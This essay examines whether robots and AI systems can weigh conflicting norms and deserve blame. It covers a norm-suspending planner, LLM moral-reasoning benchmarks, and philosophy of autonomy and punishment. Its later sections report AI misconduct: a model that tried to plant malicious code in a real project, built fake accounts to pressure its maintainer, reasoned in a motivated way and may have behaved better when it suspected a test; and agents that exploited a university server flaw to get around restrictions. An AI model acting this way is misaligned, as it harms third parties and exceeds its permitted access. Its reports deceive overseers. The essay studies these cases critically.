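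| Case | Room rule ranked first | Weights: 5 for entry, 8 for lateness | Judging the case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart drug; infection has cleared, sign still up | Stay out | Enter | Enter |
| Mild painkiller that somebody marked "urgent" by mistake | Stay out | Enter | Stay out |
| Antibiotic that can wait an hour; measles; newborn ward next | Stay out | Enter | Stay out |

Designers can make a weighted sum more sensitive by adjusting the weights for particular contexts, such as a larger penalty for entry when the next stop is the newborn ward. Each adjustment handles a case that somebody thought of, but judging the dilemma also requires working out how strong a reason is in situations that nobody listed.

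### A planner that can suspend its norms

Before Kasenberg and Scheutz, planners could already look for the course of action most likely to satisfy a whole set of temporal rules. When the rules conflict, though, the probability of satisfying all of them is zero for every course of action, so such a planner has no basis for choosing. Kasenberg and Scheutz's solution is to let the robot suspend a norm for a while, at a price. The algorithm works as follows:

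1. A program turns each norm's temporal formula into an automaton, which keeps track of whether the robot is satisfying the norm as time passes.
2. At every time step, the robot chooses a physical action and also chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, that automaton stays in its current state and the robot pays the norm's weight.
3. The planner combines the possible states of the world with the states of all the automata. It then searches for the policy with the lowest expected cost, considering only policies that satisfy the norms apart from the suspended steps.
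4. After each move, the robot reviews its history and works out the cheapest account of which norms it has suspended so far. This lets it replan after bad luck.

The cost of a course of action is the sum, over all time steps t, of

γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count for less. Without discounting, a violation that never ended would have an infinite cost.

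Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the algorithm on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. Its norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to interrupt people who are talking (5), not to get damaged (200) and not to let people get injured (40,000). With γ at 0.99, it made these choices:

| Situation | Cost of each option | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A puddle would damage the robot but will dry up in three steps | Wait: 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Wait |
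| Broken glass would damage the robot and could injure the person, who has a 0.125 chance of walking in at each step | Leave it for one step: 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuum |
| The same glass, but the robot can warn the person, who is probably still on the phone | Warn and leave the glass: 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Warn |

These choices look sensible, and they depend on probabilities as well as the importance of the norms. But the weights are so far apart that they amount almost to a priority order. If the glass were to disappear after one step, the robot would leave it there only if the chance of injury were below about 0.5%.

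The last choice also depends on the discount factor γ, and this dependence is hard to defend. After warning the person, the robot leaves the glass on the floor forever. With γ at 0.99, the dirty floor adds only 100 to the total for warning. If γ were 0.995, it would add 200, bringing the total to 203.98, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Nobody would justify either choice by citing a discount factor. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

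The method has practical limits too. The planner requires the probability of every outcome in advance, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. With ten norms, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of keeping and suspending them at every step, not counting the choice of where to move. The designers must also supply the norms and weights. In a follow-up, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), the same researchers proposed inferring the weights from demonstrations of how someone behaves when norms conflict.

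### Who does the weighing?

Suppose the hospital's designers give the room rule a cost of 5 per entry and the delivery norm a cost of 8 for a late urgent delivery. If the robot enters, it pays 5. If it waits for a nurse, the delivery may still be on time, so the expected cost is 8 times the probability of lateness:

- At a probability of 0.5, waiting costs 8 × 0.5 = 4, so the robot waits.
- At a probability of 0.9, waiting costs 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, so the robot enters.

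The robot switches from waiting to entering at a 62.5% chance of lateness. With a fixed priority order, the probability would hardly matter. A robot that ranked the room rule first would wait even if the drug were certain to be late, and one that ranked delivery first would enter to avoid a 1% chance of lateness.

The designers may seem to have done all the weighing, since they decided that a late delivery is 1.6 times as bad as an entry and the robot only multiplied. If they had set the cost of entry at 7.5, the robot would have waited at 0.9 as well.

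However, a nurse's sense of what matters also came from elsewhere, including her training, the hospital's protocols and her upbringing, and she still weighs reasons. So the origin of the robot's weights cannot by itself show that the robot isn't weighing anything.

A better test is to change the case. Some patients are isolated to protect them from other people's infections because their immune systems are failing. If the robot enters, it may infect the patient who needs the drug. A nurse who knows this will treat the room rule as more important than usual. The robot will still give entry a weight of 5, unless somebody has added a separate weight for protective isolation.

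If weighing reasons means comparing their strength in the case at hand, the robot does part of it. It estimates how likely the delivery is to be late, and this estimate determines what it does. But its designers set how much lateness and infection matter, and the robot cannot detect when those weights don't fit the case. Learning the weights from demonstrations would not change this, because the robot would still have one fixed weight for each norm.

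### Justified choices and the reasons behind them

A choice is justified if the reasons for it were at least as strong as the reasons against it, given what the agent knew or should have known. The choice does not have to turn out well. Suppose the robot enters at a probability of 0.9, and thirty seconds later a nurse who could have taken the drug in becomes free. The entry was unnecessary but still justified. If the robot had entered at a probability of 0.05 and happened to save the patient's life, the good outcome would have been luck and would not have justified the entry.

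An agent can also do something justifiable without acting for the reasons that justify it. Suppose the robot enters because the room is a short cut to the lift and drops off the urgent drug on its way through. The patient's need would have justified the entry, but it played no part in the robot's choice. If the robot still drives through the room when we send it down the same corridor with an empty tray, the drug was not its reason.

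A robot's reason for violating a norm matters for blame because, in the Path Model, blame for an intentional violation depends partly on the agent's own reasons. It also helps predict what the robot will do next. A robot that enters for the patient's sake and one that enters to take a short cut behave identically today, but only the first will stay out tomorrow when it has nothing urgent to deliver.

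### Can a machine act for the right reasons?

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) deny that machines can weigh conflicting reasons in a dilemma. They make two objections to autonomous weapons.

One objection is that good moral decisions require judgment, which nobody can reduce to a set of rules for a computer to apply. This is a serious problem for a planner like Kasenberg and Scheutz's, in which somebody has to write down every norm and weight. It applies less clearly to a language model, which learned from a vast number of examples and has no written moral code to apply unless someone gives it one. A critic could reply that the model still computes its answers, but if computing rules out judgment, and human brains also compute, then people have no judgment either.

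The other objection would hold even if a machine always did the right thing. Purves and colleagues imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He kills only legitimate targets, but it still seems wrong to send him to fight. Likewise, they argue, a machine cannot kill for the right reasons. Acting for a reason requires having beliefs and desires on one account, and taking a consideration to be a reason on another. They think machines can do neither.

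The comparison with the soldier is open to challenge, because he acts for bad reasons, while the machine, according to Purves and colleagues, acts for none. An automatic defibrillator checks a patient's heart rhythm to determine whether a shock is needed. It presumably does not act for moral reasons either, and nobody objects to using it. Purves and colleagues hope that their argument does not count against machines other than weapons, but it is hard to see why the lack of reasons should matter only when the machine is meant to kill. Perhaps killing someone shows a special disrespect if nobody has considered that person's life. In that case, it would help if the commander who sent the machine had considered it.

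Another reply is that machines can have reasons in a functional sense, as List's account of intentional agency allows. In this sense, the delivery robot's reason for entering is that the drug is likely to be late, since it would have waited if lateness had been less likely.

That reply only partly succeeds. Suppose the patient died an hour ago, but the drug is still labeled "urgent". The robot will enter the room because its reasons are the label and the clock, and the patient's need matters only because the label usually tracks it. A nurse would see that there was no longer any reason to go in. The robot therefore acts for *a* reason in the functional sense, but not for the reason that would justify entering.

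Could a more capable robot respond to the patient's need itself? In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) note a common concern that robots will lack capacities such as empathy, which people rely on in moral decisions. Empathy may well help a nurse judge how much a patient's pain matters compared with a risk of infection, but a robot might be able to estimate that from other evidence, such as the patient's face, voice and medical record. Whether the robot would then be acting for the right reason, or only tracking it very well, depends on whether acting for a reason requires more than the functional account allows, which philosophers still dispute.

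### Doing wrong without being to blame

If every available action violates a norm, the robot may seem blameworthy whatever it does. Bernard Williams, Martha Nussbaum and Ruth Barcan Marcus held a similar view about people in moral dilemmas. In 2006, the philosopher Byron Williston objected that they had assumed too close a connection between judging that one has done wrong and blaming oneself for it.

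Williston accepts that people who choose in a dilemma cannot help seeing themselves as wrongdoers. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will feel that she has wronged the patient she didn't save. In his view, she has done wrong and damaged her integrity, but she isn't blameworthy, because her action doesn't reveal any failure of character. She can and should therefore stop short of blaming herself.

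Lane (2025), in *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, rejects the idea that the doctor did wrong at all. People can reasonably feel distress after doing what was right all things considered, and some philosophers have treated this as evidence that wrongdoing is sometimes unavoidable. Lane denies that it ever is, and the principle that "ought" implies "can" supports this view. If it is wrong to give the ventilator to either patient and also wrong to give it to neither, the doctor ought to avoid all three options, which she cannot do.

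The two views differ less in the robot's case. Each of its options violates some norm, but an action can violate a norm without being wrong all things considered, so Lane can agree that the robot faces a dilemma. He and Williston would also agree that an agent is not to blame for choosing well between bad options.

So a robot might have every capacity that blame presupposes and still not deserve blame for entering the room. After the violation, the staff would still have to disinfect the robot and check whether it had carried the infection elsewhere, just as the doctor owes an explanation to the family of the patient she didn't save.

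A dilemma does not excuse everything. If the robot ran out of time because it took an unnecessary ten-minute detour, it may be to blame for getting into the dilemma.

Williston's explanation does not transfer easily to machines. The doctor is free from blame because her character is sound, but it is doubtful that a delivery robot has a character or integrity to lose. If the robot isn't blameworthy, that may simply be because it isn't the kind of thing that can be blameworthy.

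### How language models handle dilemmas

Language models increasingly plan robots' actions, and they have no list of norms with numerical weights. Training determines how a model weighs one consideration against another, and researchers have to test the model to learn how it does this.

In *DailyDilemmas*, an early attempt, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) used GPT-4 to write 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and identified which of 301 values each action would serve. For example, eating a dish you dislike because a friend cooked it serves care, while refusing it serves honesty. They then recorded which action each of six models chose and counted how often each value won or lost. The models differed considerably. GPT-4-turbo tended to favour truthfulness, by 9.4%, while Mixtral-8x7B tended to neglect it, by 9.7%. When the researchers instructed GPT-4-turbo to put particular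 values first, its choices did not reliably follow the instructions.

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones, but the study still shows a difference between language models and Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner. A hospital that wants such a planner to give more weight to infection can change the 5 to a 7. With a language model, it has to give an instruction or retrain the model, and then test whether this worked.

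Some evidence suggests that language models adjust how much weight they give a consideration depending on the case. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues with 3,302 dilemmas, each of which became more severe over five stages. The strength of the models' preferences changed with severity, but their ranking of the values mostly stayed the same. This is more flexible than using fixed weights, though a good judge would sometimes change the ranking too.

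Models also respond to things that are not reasons. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured doing nothing over acting even more than people did. In a second study, with 490 participants, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever the question. A robot with such a model might stay out if asked "Should the robot enter?" and go in if asked "Should the robot stay outside?"

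Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences did not hold up. Their result is a reason to be cautious about any study in which each question is asked in only one way.

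### Testing the reasoning instead of the verdict

Thoughtful people often disagree about dilemmas, so a verdict is weak evidence of how well someone reasoned. *MoReBench* (2025) tests the reasoning itself, using 1,000 scenarios. In about four out of ten, the AI has to act rather than give advice. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, and weighted each one by importance. Another language model then checked which criteria each model's written reasoning met.

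On average, 14 models met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations, but only 47.9% of those for logical process. Logical process comes closest to weighing reasons, because it covers how a model combines conflicting considerations and makes trade-offs between them. Scores for it ranged from 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1% for a large Qwen3 model. Performance in mathematics and programming did not predict a model's overall score on the benchmark.

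Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these results make the models look worse than they are. A good answer to a moral question doesn't have to mention everything relevant, so a model may lose points for considerations that it knows about but left out. They therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing a list of criteria for each case. These are some of the results for 100 cases:

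| Model | Philosophers' considerations that its own list covered | Score for its open-ended answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. When they rewrote those lists, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points. Even in a set of cases chosen to favour the philosophers, more than twice as many considerations appeared only in the models' lists as appeared only in the philosophers' lists.

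This is good evidence that models can identify the considerations that matter in a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, covered almost as many considerations as the best models, but its open-ended answers were much worse. Listing reasons therefore seems easier than weighing them. Zhu and Lazar distinguish the knowledge that a list demonstrates from the ability to organise it into a sound answer. A robot outside an isolation room needs that ability, and it also has to act on the answer.

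### Do the stated reasons drive the choice?

A model can write an excellent justification that had no influence on what it chose. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of this. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's step-by-step explanation can leave out what caused its answer, and Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to reason at length.

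Kasat and colleagues looked for a similar gap in moral dilemmas. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and had other models classify more than 600 responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. These stages run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the responses fell into the top two stages, compared with the researchers' estimate of about 20% for human adults. The researchers suspect that models learned to sound morally mature during training.

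They also compared the stage of each justification with the stage of the model's chosen action. The two mostly matched, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage justifications for actions that the researchers assigned to a lower stage. Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1, did this least.

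It is hard to know how much this mismatch shows, because Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice, and he thought that people at the same stage could reach opposite decisions. One person might steal a drug for his dying wife and another might refuse to, both for reasons at the highest stage, so the choice alone does not clearly belong to any stage. The more direct test is to change a fact in the model's stated reason and see whether the choice changes. If the delivery robot's explanation for entering is that the patient was in danger, engineers can rerun the case with a patient who is out of danger.

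### Judging that something is wrong and doing it anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran an experiment much like this after a real incident. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 when it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Nobody was harmed. The model was a software agent, not a robot, but it had a task to complete and a strong reason not to complete it that way.

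In its reasoning, the model had often described the maintainer as a simulated character in the test. In the full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this belief explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Then they let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it about the target and the limits of its task.

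As the researchers added more information, the model more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, and after about four additions it usually did. But its attack rate did not fall, and even with 16 additions it continued the attack in every run. Most of the other models in the experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they judged, when asked, that an attack would do harm.

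The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is worrying, but it held back in the other 22. So the instruction usually stopped the model when the facts that made the attack wrong had not. A system can evidently follow a norm without responding to the reasons behind it, as Komatsu and colleagues' distinction between the two capacities suggests.

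Depending on the model, only between 11% and 57% of the attacks involved any explicit reasoning about real harm, so many of the runs do not fit the explanation that the model considered the harm and gave it too little weight. Another explanation is that the model's goal distorted its view of the facts. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed supported the convenient conclusion that he was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

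AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgments as where thought becomes practical. The replay shows that a model's answer to a moral question need not affect what it does, so a hospital could not use an interview to establish that a robot weighs reasons properly. The robot might explain very well why it should not carry measles into a newborn ward, and then do so when behind schedule.

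A larger experiment by the same researchers shows why it matters whether an agent acts for the right reasons. They put eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that resembled the incident. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If the written reasoning is accurate, GPT-5.5 might well attack without those obstacles.

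Opus 5.5's good behaviour may not have been entirely for the right reasons either. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was due to this. If a robot stays out of isolation rooms because it suspects an inspection, it will pass inspections, but staff cannot count on it to stay out during an ordinary night shift.

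## Autonomous choice and whether robots are fit targets of blame

According to Komatsu and colleagues, a robot that people blame for an intentional violation must make an autonomous choice as well as weigh reasons. Manufacturers already call their cars and delivery robots autonomous, but that doesn't show that these machines meet the condition, because manufacturers use the word for something that has little to do with blame.

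### Three senses of autonomy

Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can perceive its surroundings, learn from experience and act without an outside operator. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, contrast this with the philosophers' sense, in which an autonomous agent governs itself. The philosophers' sense covers two different things, so there are three to keep apart:

- **Unsupervised operation:** no human controls the robot while it acts.
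- **Freedom from control:** nobody else determines what the robot chooses, whether by force, threats or tampering.
- **Authenticity:** the robot acts on values that are its own.

By "autonomy", engineers usually mean unsupervised operation, which guarantees neither freedom from control nor authenticity. Suppose a delivery robot works through the night with nobody watching it, but a technician has hidden a routine in its planner that makes it skip one ward. The technician controls that choice even if he is asleep at home when the robot makes it.

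In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma makes freedom from control a condition of moral agency. He holds that to choose freely, one must at least be the direct cause of one's own behaviour. If somebody injects you with a drug that makes you too angry to stop yourself from hitting a bystander, you have not freely chosen to hit them.

A person can also have authenticity without freedom from control, or the reverse. A nurse whose manager threatens to sack her if she reports a mistake still has her own values, but she chooses under his control. Someone who grew up in a cult and left it years ago may be free of anyone's control and still act on values the cult instilled.

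Of the three, freedom from control is the best supported as something people look for when they blame. It was one of the two best predictors of blame in the study of humans, cyborgs and robots that Brown University described.

### Noticing that an action is not one's own

In *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, Bello, Licato and Bringsjord (2015) asked what a robot would need to resist someone else's control. Komatsu and colleagues cite this work to support their statement that robots lack the capacities that blame presupposes.

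Bello and colleagues begin with evidence about which choices people regard as free, leaving aside whether determinism rules out freedom. People judge this partly by whether the action is intentional, and they ordinarily count an action as intentional only if the agent is aware of what it is doing. Bello and colleagues conclude that free choice requires self-consciousness. They also require self-control, the ability to stop an action that does not fit one's intentions.

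In one example, a man named Ben wants to ring his mother but remembers that he has to ring his sister. He dials his mother's number by mistake. He does something he had wanted to do, but not intentionally, because he doesn't realise he is doing it.

The awareness also has to be of the right kind. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar through a supermarket, thinking that some shopper with a torn bag was making a mess, until he realised that he was the shopper. Only the thought "I am making a mess" gave him a reason to look in his own trolley.

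A Canadian man named Parks drove across town and made a fatal attack on his in-laws, apparently while asleep, and the courts acquitted him of murder. The philosopher Neil Levy explains the case by saying that consciousness makes information available to the whole mind. A sleepwalker's stored routines may be able to steer a car, but information about what he is doing doesn't reach the rest of his mind, so he can't compare the action with his values and veto it.

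Bello and colleagues gave a simulated robot a simple version of both abilities. The robot had an obligation to help injured comrades. A virus hijacked its movements whenever it found an injured comrade and formed the intention to help, and forced it to attack the comrade instead. The researchers wrote the robot's knowledge in a formal logic with a special symbol for first-person thoughts. Slightly simplified, the statement

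I(a, t, action(a*, α))

means that at time t, the agent a intends that *it itself* perform the action α. The star does the work of Perry's "I". Without it, the statement would be about some robot that happens to be a.

In one run, the robot could not tell which actions were its own. When the virus made it attack its comrade, its rules for inferring intentions implied that it had intended both to help and to harm. In another run, the robot checked every action it observed itself performing for a matching first-person intention. It found no such intention behind the attack, so it shut itself down.

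Bello and colleagues therefore use "self-consciousness" to mean the ability to record one's own intentions and compare them with one's behaviour, which does not require the robot to feel anything. A delivery robot with this ability could help a hospital tell a hijacking from an entry that the robot had planned, which matters for blame. Bello and colleagues described their achievement as relatively minor. They simplified the robot's task by assuming that it perceived everything that happened, and they left giving different weights to reasons for later work.

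A more serious gap is that the check would miss a virus that changed the robot's intentions, because the robot's actions would then match its intentions. The check does detect a virus that takes over the robot's movements.

### The argument from history

Hakli and Mäkelä think that something like this deeper tampering has happened to every robot, at the factory.

Many arguments against robot responsibility rest on robots' lack of some capacity, such as consciousness. Engineers can reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant the robot every capacity that has been proposed as a requirement, including emotions, consciousness and the ability to reflect critically on its values. They argue that the robot might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired those capacities. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) goes further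 and concludes that products of engineering cannot be autonomous in the sense that responsibility requires.

The argument relies on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys nearly every minute. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has psychologists work out Ann's values and brainwashers secretly install them in Beth and erase her competing values. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. The two women are now alike in all the relevant ways, but according to Mele, Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. If he is right, whether an agent is autonomous depends partly on its past.

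Applied to robots, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent is not autonomous with respect to a value that it was compelled to have, which means that it cannot shed the value and did not itself arrange this.
3. Designers give a robot its basic values, and the robot cannot shed them.
4. Therefore, the robot is not responsible for actions rooted in those values.

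One might object that a new robot, unlike Beth, had no values of its own to lose. Mele answers by imagining a devil who creates an agent with some unsheddable values, which the agent cannot get rid of or greatly weaken, along with reasons for endorsing them. The devil has not overridden any earlier values, but it still seems reasonable to say that he compelled the agent to have these ones.

People do not choose their first values either. Genes and parents shape a child's character long before the child can reflect on it. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this but reply that only some kinds of influence undermine autonomy. They describe a boy who adopts the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to doubt his goals, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could even imagine the same story about a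 robot.

The story suggests that the origin of a value matters much less than whether its owner can shed it. The father engineered his son's character about as thoroughly as a parent can, and the son still became autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that the source of the compulsion need not be an agent, so evolution could compel people too. Many parents never chose to care about their children and could not stop if they tried. Yet nobody would say that a father who jumps into a river to save his daughter acts on a value that isn't really his. Having a value that comes from outside and can't be shed is therefore not enough to undermine autonomy, unless most people have much less autonomy than we suppose.

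Hakli and Mäkelä grant that a robot can reflect on its values and adopt the best-supported ones. This also creates a tension in their account, because such a robot can apparently shed its other values. They could answer that the robot reflects from a standpoint its designers built, just as Beth's reflection endorses whatever the brainwashers installed. But people also begin to reflect from a standpoint they did not choose.

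### Dispositions that nobody specified

Engineers now train neural networks instead of specifying most of a modern robot's dispositions by hand, and the results often surprise them. The argument from history therefore seems not to apply to such a robot, since nobody installed its dispositions the way the brainwashers installed Beth's.

Hakli and Mäkelä don't think reinforcement learning makes a robot autonomous. A robot that learns this way still needs a reward function, a formula that scores how well it is doing, because without one it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. They regard this function as a value that the designers gave the robot and that the robot cannot shed.

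In reinforcement learning, the reward function is normally part of the training program, which uses the scores to adjust the robot's network. Engineers can delete the function after training, and the network will behave exactly as before. The network may also have learned to pursue something other than what the function rewarded. For example, if a delivery robot earned points for speed in a simulated hospital where the lift was always the quickest route, it may have learned to head for lifts. So the designers' reward need not be among the robot's values.

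However, this does not make the robot's dispositions its own. In a recent example involving software agents, Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that when Anthropic's Claude models could not finish a task as given, they often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one evaluation, a model met an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a security flaw in the university's server and used it to run the calculations itself. Anthropic is now fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. The company presumably never wanted this tendency, but the models did not choose it either, and the company has to train it away.

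A disposition acquired by accident is no more authentic than one instilled deliberately. A robot would come closer to authenticity if it could revise its values for good reasons and keep the revision. A language model can revise its position during a conversation, but its weights normally stay the same, so the next conversation starts from the old dispositions. Agents that keep notes between tasks can retain a little more of such a change. The argument from history therefore counts against current robots mainly because they can do so little to change themselves, and it would not count against a robot that could do what the mercenary did.

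### Whether blame requires feeling

A robot that could weigh reasons, detect tampering and revise its values would have more or less all the capacities that Komatsu and colleagues list for intentional violations. Several philosophers would still deny that it was a fit target of blame, because it would feel nothing.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. A human who did this would be charged with war crimes, but Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be charged here. The programmers did not choose the target, and they may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose badly. The officer who launched it could not predict what it would do. Sparrow also rules out the aircraft, because we can hold something responsible only if punishing it would make sense, and a machine that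 cannot suffer cannot be punished. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* quotes the case and responds to it at length.

People blame those they cannot punish. If a drunk driver dies in the crash he caused, his victims' families will still blame him. Sparrow can reply that the driver, unlike the aircraft, was the kind of being that can be punished. Whether that is right largely depends on what punishment is for. If it is meant to protect other people, grounding the aircraft would do that, just as taking away a dangerous driver's licence does whether or not he minds. But if it is meant to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, a machine without feelings cannot be punished.

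As Hakli and Mäkelä summarise him, Rodogno holds that understanding that an action is wrong partly involves knowing that emotions such as guilt or anger would be a fitting response to it. This requires both feelings and the ability to judge when they are fitting. A dog that cowers after chewing a shoe may have the feelings, but it can't judge whether they are appropriate. A robot might instead lack the feelings, even if it could correctly identify which cases call for guilt.

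Carissa Véliz makes a similar argument in *Moral Zombies* (2021). She compares algorithms to philosophers' zombies, which behave exactly like people but have no experiences. Because an algorithm has never felt pain, she argues, it cannot understand what it means to inflict pain. Its "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with a number for the importance of each. This fairly describes a planner that assigns 5 to entering an isolation room and 8 to a late delivery.

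A nurse who has never had a kidney stone can understand that it hurts by comparing it with other pains she has had, but a robot may have no pains to compare it with. Responding in 2015 to an earlier claim that moral robots need empathy, Malle and Scheutz observed that we think something has gone wrong when somebody feels another person's pain and still acts immorally. We want empathy to make people act to reduce pain, and if a robot did this through careful thought, few people would insist that it was not acting morally.

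That is a good reply to anyone who doubts that an unfeeling robot can behave well, but it is less helpful when the robot has behaved badly. A cruel person is so blameworthy partly because he knows what pain is like and inflicts it anyway. A robot that has never felt anything could be dangerous, but it is hard to call it cruel.

Some philosophers think blame is a kind of emotional response. P. F. Strawson introduced the term "reactive attitudes" for responses to the good or ill will that others show us, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. In *Robots to Blame?* (2020), Babushkina argues that blaming a robot does not meet the rational constraints on these attitudes. This may be because such attitudes depend on the other's will. It makes sense to resent a colleague who steps on your foot out of contempt, but not one who does so because they tripped. Resenting a delivery robot would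 make sense only if it could show you contempt or consideration, and forgiving it would be odd unless it could in some way be sorry.

Babushkina also argues that blaming robots is morally wrong in itself. This is harder to accept as a general rule. A porter who swears at a robot in an empty corridor does not obviously wrong anyone. A hospital that blames its robot to avoid compensating an injured patient does act wrongly, but the wrong lies in how it treats the patient.

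These arguments apply to a robot only if it feels nothing, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. The list in the 2021 paper omits sentience. If Sparrow, Rodogno or Véliz is right, that list is too short as an account of when blame is apt, but it could still correctly describe what people assume when they blame.

### Blame as a way of changing behaviour

Blame also has a practical use that Malle and Scheutz call pedagogical, because it gives those who violate a norm reasons not to do so again. Blame can serve this purpose for a robot that can learn from criticism, even if the robot has no metaphysical free will.

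The Gradient's article argues that engineers should want robots to respond to blame. People are too unpredictable for a robot to get by with fixed rules around them, so it will make mistakes, and moral criticism is one of the main ways people learn of their own. The robot therefore needs an internal state that represents what it did wrong and how serious it was, and that causes it to rate similar actions differently in future. The article calls this state "machine guilt". It corrects behavior as human guilt does, but it need not be unpleasant.

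The delivery robot shows how this might work. It assigns a penalty of 5 to entry and 8 to lateness, so it enters whenever the chance of lateness is above 5 / 8, or 62.5%. Suppose it enters when the chance is 80%, and the infection-control nurse tells it that this was wrong. Machine guilt raises the penalty for entry to 7. The threshold is now 7 / 8, or 87.5%, so the robot waits the next time the chance of lateness is 80%.

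A technician could have typed in the 7 with the same result, and nobody would call that blaming the robot. The nurse's criticism is different because the robot changes in response to what she tells it. But a robot that raised the cost of entry whenever anybody scolded it would soon fail to deliver drugs that patients need. To respond well, it would have to consider whether the nurse was right. She may not have known that the drug was urgent, in which case the robot should tell her and leave the number unchanged. That requires the robot to assess reasons, including reasons that conflict. So for blame to regulate a robot sensibly, the robot needs much the same capacities that Komatsu and colleagues describe.

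Others would set a lower standard. They see holding people responsible as largely a way of conditioning them, one that reflects whether they can comply with moral norms, whatever their reasons. A robot that reliably followed moral rules could then belong to the moral community, at least as far as behaviour goes. But a well-trained guide dog might qualify too, and few people think it deserves blame. Blame can also be effective when it is undeserved. If a ward manager publicly reprimands the wrong nurse, everyone on the ward may become more careful.

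Functional accounts still require the agent to respond to reasons, but not to feel anything. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed one for organisations in *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that an agent is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge which options are right or wrong, and has enough control to act on that judgment. A company can meet these conditions even if it has no feelings beyond those of its staff, and people do blame oil companies for spills. List has since applied the same approach to AI systems. Daniel Tigard, in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), also looks for a workable sense in which people can hold such systems responsible.

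The comparison with companies is limited. A fine hurts a company because its managers and shareholders care about money and reputation, but a fine on the delivery robot would hurt only its owner. Hakli and Mäkelä do not accept that companies are responsible in their own right either, because a company's members stay in control of it. They point out that robots are more independent in this respect, since a robot can act without continuous human control and a company cannot act without its people.

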